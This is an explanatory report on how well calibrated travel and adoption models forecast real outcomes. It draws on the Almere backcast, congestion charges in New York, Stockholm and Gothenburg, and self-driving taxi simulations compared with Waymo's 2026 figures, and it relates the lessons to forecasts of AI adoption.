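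The Bass equation shows how this can happen with AI. Suppose 10% of the eventual adopters have adopted. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, the remaining firms adopt at a rate of 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 7% a year. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the rate is also 7%. But once half of the eventual adopters have adopted, the rate is 23% in the first version and 15% in the second. The choice between them also matters for policy, because a subsidy for early adopters has a larger knock-on effect when imitation is strong.

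Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, studied how much data it takes to separate such effects. They simulated a riverside town in which residents abandon their homes in response to floods they have experienced and empty neighbouring homes. They then tried to recover the model's four parameters from the simulated records. The estimated effects of floods and of neighbours had a correlation of −0.66, so a weaker response to floods could partly make up for a stronger response to neighbours.

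Fifty years of records on 100 individual homes narrowed the range of plausible parameter values considerably, but with only the yearly total of empty homes, the posterior for some important parameters stayed close to the prior. Neighbours did influence each other, but the totals gave essentially no statistical evidence of it. Records of at least 50 individual homes gave strong evidence of this influence after only ten years, and adding homes generally helped more than adding years.

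The same probably holds for AI adoption. National adoption rates combine all firms, so even many more years of data may not show whether firms imitate each other. A modeller would learn more from following the same firms over time and recording which of their competitors, suppliers and neighbours already use AI.

Better search methods don't solve this problem. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) used an AI agent to calibrate a disease model with ten parameters, and reduced the error to between a hundredth and a thousandth of an older search method's. But when nothing restricted the search, the closely fitted model had values that made no medical sense, because the probability that a precancerous lesion would regress oscillated from one age group to the next.

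### The Almere backcast

The backcast for the Dutch city of Almere tested whether a better fit leads to better predictions. Mouw compared a four-step model with Octavius, a program that simulates individual travellers and their tours. Octavius did not yet simulate coordination between household members, as a full activity-based model can.

Mouw checked both models against the national travel survey for the base year, 2017, and for a backcast to 2010. To get enough trips, Mouw combined the survey years 2014 to 2017 for the base year and 2010 to 2013 for the backcast. The trip-length error is the gap between the number of trips in the model and in the survey, averaged across distance bands.

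| 2017 / 2010 | Survey | Octavius | Four-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in car trip lengths | – | 1,253 / 1,524 | 7,465 / 9,511 |
| Number of trips, relative to the survey | – | 0.86 / 0.73 | 1.42 / 1.22 |
| Car share of shopping trips | 48% / 57% | Almost no change | 48% / about 69% |

Octavius fitted the 2017 trip lengths about six times as closely as the four-step model, and it was still much closer in 2010. But its error grew by 22% between the two years, compared with 27% for the four-step model. Mouw judges the predictions by this growth, because the 2017 error reflects how well each model was calibrated, and concludes that neither model predicted better.

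That standard is reasonable here. Mouw had fitted the constants in Octavius to surveys that include the backcast years, so its low error in 2010 was not purely the result of prediction. The four-step model was also at a disadvantage, because Mouw replaced its input data but had no time to refit the function that determines how far people travel.

A model's error can shrink by accident. Both models predicted fewer trips for 2010 than for 2017, mainly because Almere had fewer residents in 2010. The survey recorded more trips for 2010, because people made 2.78 trips a day from or to home in the earlier period and 2.45 in the later one. The four-step model's overestimate was therefore smaller for 2010 (22%) than for 2017 (42%), although the model got the direction of change wrong.

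Shopping trips changed the most clearly, with their observed car share falling by nine percentage points between 2010 and 2017. Octavius showed almost no change, while the four-step model showed a change of about 21 points. Some of the observed change may be due to chance, since the survey had only 2,884 usable trips for 2014 to 2017 across all purposes.

Mouw suspects that a few dominant terms in Octavius mask its response to changes in the inputs. In one example, the attractiveness of driving is 11.6 points for a woman aged 45 to 65 in a two-car household. A term for the destinations she can reach by car contributes 9.3 of those points, the option constant 1.2, and her age only 0.2.

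The size of these terms doesn't prove the point, however, because a logit rule responds only to differences between options. The destination term is also 9.6 for cycling, so most of it cancels out. The constants are a more likely cause. They are 1.2 for driving and −2.2 for public transport, a gap of 3.4 points, whereas owning two cars favours driving over public transport by 2.2 points. Constants this large can produce the right shares in the base year even if the effects of the other inputs are too weak, so a good fit doesn't rule this out. Mouw recommends checking for it with a sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time.

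The inputs, like travel habits in Almere, may also have changed too little to properly test how the models respond. Mouw adapted the 2017 transport network because the 2010 version was not usable in time, and estimated some of the 2010 data from later figures.

Octavius did have an advantage for subgroups. When Mouw lowered car ownership in one zone from 71% to 61%, the car share of trips fell from 48% to 38% in Octavius. In the four-step model it rose from 53% to 59%, because the model turned drivers and some cyclists into car passengers. Octavius also showed less cycling when the share of immigrants in a zone rose, in line with Dutch research, while the four-step model ignores ethnicity. Mouw tested only seven zones and compared the results with general findings, not with what happened in those zones.

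A modeller of AI adoption could easily repeat the problem with the constants. If they gave every sector its own constant, the model would match the survey in every sector, but the match would not show how firms respond to a lower price or a better product. This problem matters more for AI than it did in Almere, because the inputs of an AI forecast will change much more in seven years.

### Two ceilings, one early record

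A short record can leave the most important parameter of an adoption forecast undetermined. Take the logistic curve, a simple S-shaped curve that the Bass equation produces when all adoption comes from imitation:

share in year t = K / [1 + A × exp(−rt)]

K is the adoption ceiling, r is the speed of growth, and A sets the starting point. Suppose surveys find that 4% of firms use AI in year 0 and 10% in year 2. A curve with a ceiling of 30% passes through both points if A is 6.5 and r is 0.59. A curve with a ceiling of 80% also passes through both if A is 19 and r is 0.50.

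| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 22% | 31% |
| 10 | 29% | 71% |

The curves differ by about a tenth of a percentage point in year 1 and one point in year 3, but by 42 points in year 10. A modeller with data for only the first three years could fit either curve to that data almost perfectly.

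Solving for the ceiling from the first three years doesn't help, because tiny differences in the data change the answer greatly. If the survey finds 6.5% in year 1, the three points imply a ceiling of 32%. If it finds 6.4%, they imply 64%. At 6.3%, growth is still speeding up in percentage terms, and no logistic curve fits. A random sample of 1,000 firms would have a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. Even in year 3, the gap between the curves is smaller than the eight-point jump in the Census Bureau's series when the bureau changed its question.

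An agent-based model has the same problem, but it can be harder to see because the ceiling may not be an explicit parameter. The ceiling then depends on how many simulated firms never adopt because their thresholds are too high or their expected gains too small. Early data describe the firms that adopted first, so the modeller has to assume what the most reluctant firms are like.

Later data would distinguish the two curves, because yearly growth peaks soon after year 3 with a ceiling of 30% but keeps rising until about year 6 with a ceiling of 80%. Forecasters who can't wait could look at groups that started using AI earlier. Among very large American firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% already used AI last winter. This rules out a ceiling of 30% for those firms, though not for small restaurants.

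Surveys could also ask firms without AI whether they have any task for it and what would make them adopt it. If half of all firms saw no use for AI at any price, a ceiling of 80% would be hard to defend, although firms may change their minds as AI improves. Repeated surveys of the same firms would show whether a slowdown comes instead from firms abandoning AI. Even these data would not establish where the ceiling is if better or cheaper AI raises it.

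### Signs of trouble in a calibrated model

A reader can start by counting the parameters and the targets. The two curves above have three parameters (K, A and r) and only two targets, so both fit exactly. A perfect fit is usually easy to get when a model has more parameters than targets. More targets help only if they contain different information, and twenty survey results along one smooth curve may contain little more information than three would. The parameter count should include values that the modeller set by hand. Hickert and colleagues found that supposedly automatic calibration of traffic models hides many choices made by hand, including which parameters to leave out and what range to allow for the others.

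Another warning sign is a constant that the modeller refits every year. Suppose AI adoption is 10%, 14% and 20% in three successive years. A logit rule with only a constant for AI matches all three if the constant is −2.20, then −1.82, then −1.39. The model fits every year but can't forecast the fourth without a forecast of the constant. A reader can check such a model by comparing this year's adoption with what last year's constant would have predicted.

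Modellers sometimes call a model "calibrated" without having matched it to observed outcomes. Li, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Exploring Dissatisfaction in Bus Route Reduction through LLM-Calibrated Agent-Based Modeling*, used the language model GPT-4o, with examples from earlier research, to set how much different passengers mind waiting, transfers and crowding. The values may be sensible, but they are informed assumptions until someone compares the simulation's output with how passengers behave.

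A long-range adoption forecast should give an interval for the ceiling, along with the range the modeller considered possible before using the data. If that range was 20% to 90% and the calibrated interval is 25% to 88%, the ceiling is still almost entirely an assumption. If the forecast gives only a single ceiling, the reader can ask for the results with ceilings of 30% and 80%.

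## Checking the response to a price: congestion charges

Too little changed in Almere for the backcast to test how well travel models predict the response to change. A congestion charge, a fee for driving into a busy part of a city, is a better test. It changes one price on a known date while roads, homes and jobs stay much the same, so most of the change in traffic just after it starts should come from the price. Forecasts for new toll roads, which have mostly been too high, don't isolate the effect of price because they also depend on how fast the area grows.

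New York, Stockholm and Gothenburg each used a travel model to forecast the effect of a charge and then introduced one.

### New York's forecasts

New York charges drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The MTA, which runs the city's public transport and now the toll, prepared its forecasts with the region's activity-based model. The model was calibrated to 2010, the year of the household travel survey it was based on. It forecast that 716,150 vehicles would enter the zone on an average weekday in 2023 with no toll.

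The seven toll schemes had peak tolls for cars of between $9 and $23. The $9 scheme reduced the number of vehicles entering by 15.4%, and one of the $23 schemes reduced it by 19.9%. But these two schemes differed in more than price. The $23 scheme, for example, exempted taxis and gave drivers credit for tolls they had already paid at the tunnels. The MTA's *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Reevaluation 2* (2024) allows a cleaner comparison because it covers the toll the city finally adopted, which keeps the same rules while the price rises in three steps.

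| Peak toll for cars | Period | Vehicles entering | Vehicle-miles, zone and ring highways |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 2025 to 2027 | −13.4% | −6.4% |
| $12 | 2028 to 2030 | −15.5% | −7.6% |
| $15 | From 2031 | −17.3% | −8.9% |

Each of the first nine dollars of the charge removes about 1.5% of the original traffic, and each of the next six removes only about 0.65%. A likely reason is that many drivers were only passing through the zone and can avoid even a small toll by driving around it. The drivers who remain have more reason to pay. In the original $9 scheme, the number of vehicles entering the zone fell by 15.4%, but car journeys that start or end there fell by only 5.0%.

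### The first year of the toll

The $9 toll began on 5 January 2025. According to MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, or about 73,000 fewer a day. The model correctly forecast a fall in traffic, but its forecast for the original $9 scheme was 40% too large.

Part of this error comes from the inputs, because the toll that New York introduced was cheaper than the original scheme with the same peak price. Drivers who use the tunnels get up to $3 back, and the night toll is $2.25 instead of $5. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip and Uber passengers $1.50, whereas the original scheme charged the vehicle the full toll every trip. Drivers on low incomes pay half price after ten trips in a month. A weekday peak period that is two hours longer partly offsets these reductions. Together, these changes account for the drop in the MTA's forecast from 15.4% to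 13.4%. The remaining gap of 2.4 percentage points is a better measure of how wrong the model was about behaviour, but it could also have other causes.

The forecast used pre-pandemic traffic as its baseline, while the reported figures imply that only about 660,000 vehicles a day would have entered without the toll. The forecast also describes weekdays, whereas the MTA's daily average evidently includes weekends, since its total of 27 million fewer vehicles works out at 74,000 for every day of the year. Subway trips into the zone rose by 9% in the same year, although the model's forecast for the $9 scheme was a rise of only 1.2% in public transport journeys to, from and within the zone. The toll can hardly explain the whole difference, and whatever else brought people into Manhattan probably brought some of them by car.

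Checking only the total number of vehicles would have made the forecast look more accurate than it was. With the adopted toll, the model implied about 620,000 vehicles a day, 5% more than the roughly 590,000 implied by the reported figures. But it forecast that the toll would remove 96,000 vehicles, 30% more than the reported 73,000. Its baseline was also too high, so the two errors partly cancelled out. A test of price sensitivity therefore has to compare the change, not just the level. Similarly, a model may correctly forecast how many firms will use AI after a price cut but get the effect of the cut wrong, because it started from the wrong number.

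The MTA reports that vehicle-miles in the zone fell by 7.1%. For the original $9 scheme, the model forecast a fall of 5.5% on the streets inside the zone and 9.1% on the highways, bridges and tunnels around it, or 7.8% for the two combined. If the MTA's figure covers only the streets where the toll applies, it should be compared with the 5.5% forecast, not the 7.8%. In that case, driving there fell by more than forecast, while the number of vehicles entering fell by less. No single change to the model's price sensitivity would correct both errors, since a weaker response would improve the forecast for entries and worsen the one for vehicle-miles.

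### A spreadsheet as a rival

New York also had a much simpler forecast, from a spreadsheet model of the city's traffic that Charles Komanoff, a transport consultant who campaigned for the toll, has maintained for nearly two decades. State officials used an earlier version when they wrote the law that authorised the toll. Before the toll began, Komanoff forecast in Tribeca Citizen's *ICYMI, Congestion pricing is back* that speeds in the zone would rise by 5% to 6%. O'Shaughnessy's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* reports that the spreadsheet's forecast shortly after the toll began was a rise of 4% to 5%, with net revenue of at least $60 million a month.

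Whether the speed forecast came true depends on the source and the baseline. The MTA, which runs the toll and has an interest in its success, reports that weekday speeds in the zone were 4% higher than in 2024. But according to O'Shaughnessy, speeds appear to have barely risen by the end of the year in taxi and Uber trip records, which are independent of the MTA. In the same records, speeds fell by 5% a year from 2022 to 2024. If that decline would have continued without the toll, the toll kept speeds about 5% higher than they would otherwise have been, as the spreadsheet predicted. If it would have stopped anyway, the toll had almost no effect on speeds.

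Revenue is easier to compare because both models forecast it. The official model forecast $500 million in the first year, and the MTA collected more than $550 million after expenses, about $46 million a month. The official forecast was about 10% too low and the spreadsheet's about 30% too high. The spreadsheet's error may have little to do with price sensitivity. It assumed that 1% of cars entering were making a free second trip that day and that 4% of vehicles avoided the toll. O'Shaughnessy calculates that if the true rates were 10% and 12%, revenue would be lower by $3 million and $6 million a month, respectively, but nobody outside the MTA can check those rates. One output in one year isn't enough to tell which model is better.

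A forecaster measuring how firms respond to a cheaper AI service would find it even harder to establish a baseline. AI adoption was rising by nearly a percentage point a month in 2026, so a rise after a price cut could just be the existing trend. Comparing customers who received the lower price with similar customers who did not would help separate the effect of the price cut from that trend.

### Stockholm and Gothenburg

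Stockholm had a much steadier baseline. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson 2014) reports that traffic into and out of the inner city had hardly grown for about 15 years when the city introduced a charge in January 2006. Drivers paid between 1 and 2 euros each time they passed one of 18 checkpoints, up to 6 euros a day. Traffic past the checkpoints fell by about 22%. The city ended the charge after seven months, as planned, and traffic went most of the way back up. When the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell again to roughly its level during the trial, a sequence that few causes other than the charge could produce.

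Between the two charging periods, traffic stayed 5% to 10% below its 2005 level, although roadworks and faulty equipment make the exact figure uncertain. Eliasson thinks some drivers had formed new habits. A plain logit rule has no memory, so it would forecast a full return once the price went back to zero. Firms that reorganise their work around a cheap AI service might likewise keep using it after the price rises, and a model would need a rule for this.

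The city had set the charge to reduce traffic by 10% to 15%. The forecast was separate from this target and came from Sampers, the Swedish national travel model, which is closer to a four-step model than to an activity-based one. Sampers uses logit rules to predict travellers' choices and calculates a single average travel time on each road for the whole morning or afternoon peak. Travellers in the model can't leave earlier or later to avoid the charge.

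Researchers who compared the forecast with the outcome reached rather different conclusions. Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, conclude that the model was good enough for designing the charge and did considerably better than experts' unaided judgement, although it missed the large fall in queuing times. *The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) finds that the model overestimated the effect on traffic and substantially underestimated the effect on travel times. These conclusions are compatible, because a forecast can be accurate enough to decide where to put checkpoints and still be far off on how much time drivers will save.

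The error in forecasting queues mattered because time savings make up most of the economic benefit of a charge. On the main roads into and out of the city, delays fell by a third in the morning peak and by half in the afternoon. Sampers calculates the delay on each road from the traffic on that road alone, but a queue can back up and block the roads behind it, so removing some cars frees traffic far from the checkpoints.

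Saifuzzaman, Engelson and colleagues (2015), in *Stockholm congestion charging*, later tested two models that do simulate such queues and let drivers change their departure time. One of them, METROPOLIS, follows each vehicle, much as an agent-based model would. The researchers calibrated both models to Stockholm without the charge, then added it. Both reproduced the overall results of the trial, but they gave substantially different estimates of how much the charge benefited society. A city would most want to know that benefit, and matching the observed traffic was not enough to establish it.

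Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013, and planners again used Sampers. Public transport carried only 26% of the affected commuters there, compared with 77% in Stockholm before its charge. *Forecasting effects of congestion charges* (West, Börjesson and Engelson, 2016) compared the model's forecasts with traffic counts.

| Traffic past the checkpoints | Model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
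| Morning peak | −11% | −12% |
| Afternoon peak | −11% | −12% |
| Off-peak | −7% | −10% |
| Whole day | −9% | −10% |

The model also came close on travel times, predicting an average saving of 14.0% on selected roads, compared with an actual saving of 14.6%. Long queues that block other roads are rarer in Gothenburg, so Sampers' main weakness mattered less. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2014) found that drivers responded similarly in the two cities, but that the accuracy of the forecasts differed. A model that forecasts well in one city may therefore forecast poorly in another, even when people in both behave similarly.

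These figures, however, rely partly on data from after the charge began. West and colleagues used a version of the model with roads and land use updated to 2013, and they lowered the charge in it after seeing how much drivers really paid. Drivers in Gothenburg pay only once if they pass several checkpoints within an hour. The model had predicted that this rule would make 30% of passages free, but the true figure was 45%, partly because the model did not account for people who drove in and back out within the hour. With the original, higher charge, it would have overestimated the fall in traffic. The close match shows that the model predicted drivers' response well when given the price they actually paid, which the planners had not known in advance.

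### What an hour is worth

In Gothenburg, many drivers can choose between paying the charge and taking a longer route without one. Their choice depends largely on their value of travel time, the amount they would pay to save an hour. West and colleagues give the cost of a route as

cost = αT + βD + C

where T is the travel time in hours, D the distance in kilometres and C the charge. The value of travel time is α, and β is the cost of driving a kilometre.

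Suppose the charge is 1.50 euros and the free route covers the same distance but takes 12 minutes longer. Paying is worthwhile for anyone who values an hour at more than 1.50 / 0.2 = 7.50 euros. To forecast how many drivers will pay, the modeller needs to know how many value an hour at more than that.

The planners first took these values from a national survey in which drivers made hypothetical choices between faster, more expensive trips and slower, cheaper ones. The median for commuters was 5.0 euros an hour. With that value, most drivers in the model took detours wherever a free route existed. The planners thought this unlikely, partly because of what had happened in Stockholm. The value also implied a driving cost of only 5 cents a kilometre, which barely covers fuel.

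They turned to a second survey, which showed residents of Gothenburg pairs of routes between well-known landmarks. In eight of the 13 choices, one of the routes had a charge. The survey gave no travel times or distances, so people had to rely on what they knew of the city. The researchers added the times from the road network afterwards. The median was 10.8 euros an hour, more than twice the earlier figure, so the planners moved the whole distribution up to match.

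In the example above, about 38% of commuters pay the charge under the original distribution and about 61% under the adjusted one. With the same drivers, roads and charge, whether most commuters pay depends on which survey the modeller trusts.

The second survey was also hypothetical, so how a survey presents a choice can matter as much as whether the choice is real. *Accuracy of the Gothenburg congestion charges forecast* (West, Börjesson and Engelson, 2016) also suggests that the model may have left out a preference for large roads. In the second survey, people tended to prefer these roads even when they were slower, longer and subject to the charge. A high value of travel time may partly stand in for that preference, much as an option constant stands in for whatever a formula omits. If so, 10.8 euros would be the wrong value for a city where the free route is the large road.

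Asking people afterwards doesn't necessarily help either. Eliasson reports that in Stockholm, a comparison of drivers' answers with traffic counts suggested that drivers hadn't noticed about three quarters of the reduction in their trips. Many drove into the city only occasionally, so they may not have noticed making one trip fewer.

Surveys that ask managers what they would pay for an AI service, or whether they would cancel it at a higher price, probably have similar weaknesses. The modeller can't copy the Swedish correction, because nobody knows whether managers overstate or understate their response to price. Instead, the modeller could look for a real price change and use account records to compare what customers said they would do with what they did.

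The model also has to apply the price to whoever pays it. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that company cars make up 37% of the passenger cars passing Stockholm's checkpoints and 21% in Gothenburg. It also reports that their number increased when the cities raised the charges, because the employer pays, not the driver. Similarly, if an employer pays for an employee's AI subscription, a higher price affects the employee's use only if the employer cancels or limits the subscription.

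### Where the traffic went

New York's model forecast that many drivers would go around the zone. MTA's *Appendix 4A.2, Transportation* (2023) describes drivers between New Jersey and Brooklyn, Queens or Long Island switching to routes through Upper Manhattan, the Bronx or Staten Island. Under the original $9 scheme, the model forecast 0.2% more vehicle-miles in the outermost part of the city. That is 67,000 more miles a day, some of them through neighbourhoods that already had heavy traffic. One of the seven schemes raised forecast midday traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway by 5%.

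Komanoff disputed this in Streetsblog NYC's *COUNTERPOINT* when the forecasts came out, noting that detours accounted for 72% to 82% of the forecast reduction in traffic. By Komanoff's reading, the toll would eliminate only about 4,400 vehicle trips a day, whereas the spreadsheet gave 25,000.

Komanoff suspected that the official model used too low a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. For increases in existing tolls, the MTA's consultants had used an elasticity of about 0.1, so that a 10% higher toll means 1% fewer vehicles. That figure can't be applied directly to a new toll, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. The calculation has to start from the cost of the whole trip, including fuel and parking. If the toll raises that cost by a third, an elasticity of 0.1 implies only about 3% fewer trips. Komanoff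 thought the true effect would be three or four times as large, but acknowledged that this was a guess. An activity-based model would normally get its price response from the weights in its logit rules, not from a fixed elasticity. But the warning also applies to forecasts for AI services, because a modeller can't use the response to a rise from $20 to $22 a month to forecast what happens when a free service starts to charge.

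The outcome gives Komanoff some support. The MTA reports that traffic fell by 7.4% on the Cross Bronx Expressway and by 7.1% on the Major Deegan Expressway, also in the Bronx. Traffic fell by 5% on a highway in Brooklyn and Queens. These three highways do not represent the whole outer city, and falls of that size so far from the zone probably had other causes besides the toll. A larger decline could also hide a small diversion. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a large shift of traffic to the Bronx. If fewer drivers than expected went around the zone, that would also help explain why the number of vehicles entering it fell by less than forecast.

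People in Stockholm had feared a similar shift to the outer ring roads, but it did not appear. About 25% of car trips past the checkpoints disappeared. Eliasson estimates that commuters who switched to public transport accounted for ten of those 25 percentage points, people who chose other destinations or made fewer shopping and leisure trips for six, and deliveries, taxis and other professional traffic for five. Drivers who switched to the free bypass accounted for less than two. These estimates are rough, since season and trend also affect travel, but they show that drivers responded in many ways besides taking a detour.

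In Gothenburg, where detours are easier, the model correctly predicted the total fall in traffic but overestimated the fall on main roads and considerably underestimated it on local streets. It also predicted that the charge would reduce the total number of commuting trips by car and public transport, but a travel survey suggested that nearly all the commuters who stopped driving had switched to public transport.

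The forecasts got the direction of the change right in all three cities. In New York and Gothenburg, the forecast fall in traffic was within about three percentage points of the reported fall once the model had roughly the right charge. It was much harder to predict where the traffic went, because that depends on every alternative, not just on the option whose price has changed. An AI vendor that raises its price might therefore get a usable forecast of how many customers it will lose, but a poor one of how many will move to a rival, use a free service or stop using AI.

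## Forecasts of self-driving taxis against what happened

Self-driving taxis are a harder test for a travel model than congestion charges, which changed the price of trips people were already making. Modellers had to forecast demand for a service nobody had used. Self-driving taxis are also an AI product, so the results are directly relevant to forecasts of AI adoption. Several of the early simulations covered Austin, Texas, where passengers can now order a self-driving taxi.

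### How a fleet enters the simulation

To add a self-driving fleet to a travel model, the modeller needs to know how many cars it has, how the operator sends them to passengers, what a ride costs and how passengers value their time on board.

Fagnant, Kockelman and Bansal (2015), in *Operations of a Shared Autonomous Vehicle Fleet for the Austin, Texas Market*, found the fleet size by simulating a trial day. Whenever someone had waited ten minutes and still had no free car within ten minutes' drive, the program created a new car for them. The researchers then simulated a second day with the fleet fixed at that size and took their results from that day.

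Every five minutes, the program sent the nearest free cars to waiting travellers, starting with those who had waited longest. It also divided the city into two-mile squares and moved idle cars between neighbouring squares when one had over five cars more or fewer than it was expected to need. Moving cars early shortens the wait but adds empty miles.

The fare and the value of time matter only if travellers can refuse the taxi, in which case a logit rule compares it with the car and the bus. Passengers can read or rest on the way, so modellers usually assume they would pay less to avoid an hour on board than an hour at the wheel. Simoni and colleagues cut this value of time from about $18 to $9 an hour, although they note that researchers disagree on whether automation changes it much.

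They also needed an option constant for the self-driving taxi, which had no observed share, and set it to zero. This leaves out any reluctance to get into a car without a driver, whereas their constant for public transport includes reluctance to use it.

### Fleets with a fixed number of passengers

Fagnant and colleagues simulated a fleet of self-driving taxis in a central area of 12 by 24 miles. They assigned the fleet about 56,000 trips a day within that area, 1.3% of the region's total, without modeling who would choose a self-driving taxi. The fleet needed 1,977 cars. Passengers waited one minute on average, and empty cars added about 8% to the miles driven. Each taxi could replace about nine private cars, though Fagnant and colleagues consider this figure too high, partly because people would still need some way to leave the area.

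A second study, *Dynamic Ride-Sharing and Fleet Sizing for a System of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (Fagnant and Kockelman, 2016), added fares and costs. It assumed a fare of $1 a mile, when an ordinary Austin taxi cost $3.65 a mile including the tip. With cars at $70,000 each and running costs of 50 cents a mile, the simulated operator earned a return of 19% a year. But the number of trips did not depend on the fare, so the study shows that an operator with that many passengers could make a profit charging $1 a mile, but not that this fare would attract that many passengers.

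Summaries of such results need checking against the original. Fagnant and colleagues describe an earlier version of this result as cutting taxi fares by around a third, but a fare of $1 instead of $3.65 would be a cut of almost three quarters.

Other simulations assigned all of a city's car trips to a shared fleet. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, did this for Lisbon. In *On The Impact of Replacing Private Cars with Autonomous Shuttles*, Bogdoll, Karsch and colleagues (2023) simulated a ban on private cars in Berlin, using travel patterns from 2011 and two forecasts for 2050. They chose a ban to avoid having to predict adoption.

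When the ban covered only the inner city, people waited 22 minutes on average for a shuttle, and one in twenty waited more than an hour and a half. In the Berlin simulation, idle shuttles stayed where they had dropped off their last passenger, whereas the Austin program moved them towards expected demand. This probably explains part of the gap between Berlin's 22 minutes and Austin's one minute, so simulated waits depend on the dispatch rule as much as on the city.

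### How the fare changed demand in Austin

In *Tracking a System of Shared Autonomous Vehicles Across the Austin, Texas Network*, Liu, Kockelman and colleagues (2017) let simulated travellers choose how to travel. They used the planning agency's forecast of trips for 2020 and tested four per-mile fares, each with a flat fee of $1 per ride. The share of trips by self-driving taxi ranged from 9.2% to 50.9% across the four fares.

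The assumptions Liu and colleagues made explain why. They value an hour of driving at $17.67, an hour as a passenger at $8.84 and an hour of waiting at $35.34. The table uses these values for a ten-mile trip that takes 20 minutes, and assumes a two-minute wait, about the average that their simulated travellers expected.

| | Money | Time on board | Wait | Total cost of the trip | Share of all trips in the region |
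|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own car, 60 cents a mile | $6.00 | $5.89 | – | $11.89 | – |
| Taxi, 50 cents a mile | $6.00 | $2.95 | $1.18 | $10.13 | 50.9% |
| Taxi, 75 cents a mile | $8.50 | $2.95 | $1.18 | $12.63 | 12.9% |
| Taxi, $1 a mile | $11.00 | $2.95 | $1.18 | $15.13 | 10.5% |
| Taxi, $1.25 a mile | $13.50 | $2.95 | $1.18 | $17.63 | 9.2% |

Only the fare differs between the four runs, so it accounts for the whole spread in the taxi's share. Nearly all of the spread comes between 50 and 75 cents, where the taxi goes from cheaper than driving to more expensive and its share falls by 38 percentage points. Raising the fare by another 50 cents lowers the share by less than four points. Most of the remaining passengers probably come from the roughly 15% of households without a car, who can choose only between the taxi and public transport.

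Other assumptions determine where the drop occurs. If passengers valued their time as highly as drivers do, the 50-cent trip would cost $13.07, and driving would cost less than a taxi at every fare. The cost of driving matters just as much, but the paper puts it at 60 cents a mile in its method section and 20 cents in its conclusions. At 20 cents, the drive in the example would cost $7.89, less than any of the taxi rides, so a share of 50.9% fits the higher figure much better.

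The waiting times did not feed back into demand either. Travellers first chose the taxi based on a random wait, and a separate program then calculated their actual waits, which averaged just over three minutes. A shortage of cars could therefore leave some requests unserved, but no traveller would switch to driving as a result.

### Simulating who would own a self-driving car

To forecast private ownership of self-driving cars, Bansal and Kockelman surveyed 2,167 Americans in June 2015 for *Forecasting Americans’ Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*. They asked how much people would pay to add full self-driving to a car. About 59% said they would pay nothing, and the average was $5,857.

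In the simulation, each household decides every year whether to buy, sell or replace a car, or do nothing. A household that buys a new car gets a self-driving one if it is willing to pay at least the price of the technology, which starts at $40,000. Households do not influence each other. Bansal and Kockelman varied how quickly the price falls and how quickly people's willingness to pay rises. The last two columns show the share of all privately owned cars and light trucks that would be fully self-driving.

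| Willingness to pay, yearly rise | Price, yearly fall | 2025 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5.2% | 24.8% |
| 0% | 10% | 10.2% | 43.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 10.8% | 43.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 15.1% | 70.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 13.8% | 59.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 19.4% | 87.2% |

The price assumption accounts for less of the spread than the assumption about willingness to pay. A faster fall in price adds 19 to 28 percentage points in 2045, depending on the row, while raising the growth in willingness to pay from 0% to 10% adds 35 to 44. The price assumption therefore explains roughly 30% to 45% of the 62 points between the lowest and highest results.

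The assumptions about price and willingness to pay are hard to separate because the rule compares the two. Halving the price leads the same households to buy as doubling willingness to pay, so the second and third rows are almost identical.

The assumption that willingness to pay grows 10% a year for three decades is also extreme. It would rise 17-fold, so the average American would be willing to pay about $100,000 for a technology that would cost about $1,700 with the faster fall in price.

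Some of the growth comes from a guess about households that said they would pay nothing for the technology. In all the scenarios in the table, Bansal and Kockelman replaced each answer of zero with a low amount taken from similar households. For many of these households, that amount then reaches the price at about the same time. In the 5% and 10% scenario, the share rises by only seven percentage points between 2035 and 2040, but by 25 in the next five years. The jump looks like the result of households imitating each other, but the model doesn't include imitation.

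### Self-driving taxis in late 2026

The clearest record of a real service comes from Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Other companies also run such taxis, so Waymo's figures are not national totals.

Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The service opened gradually, and tens of thousands of people had signed up for access. In October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could order a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a further expansion within a single week later that month.

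Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. The German blog post *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's estimates from the start of September: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin. With the smaller cities, the total is at least 3,600.

Ridership is best documented in California, where companies report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. But the third quarter as a whole had 3% fewer rides than the second, and the weak months coincided with a pause of more than two months in Waymo's use of freeways.

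### A real fleet of the simulated size

Waymo's California fleet is now about as large as the one Fagnant and colleagues simulated for Austin in 2015. This allows a rough check of their predictions of how a fleet would operate, regardless of why people use it.

| | Simulated fleet in Austin | Waymo in California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1,977 | More than 2,100 |
| Trips a day | About 56,000 | About 51,000 |
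| Trips a day per car | 28.5 | At most about 24 |
| Average trip | 5.2 miles | 4.25 miles |
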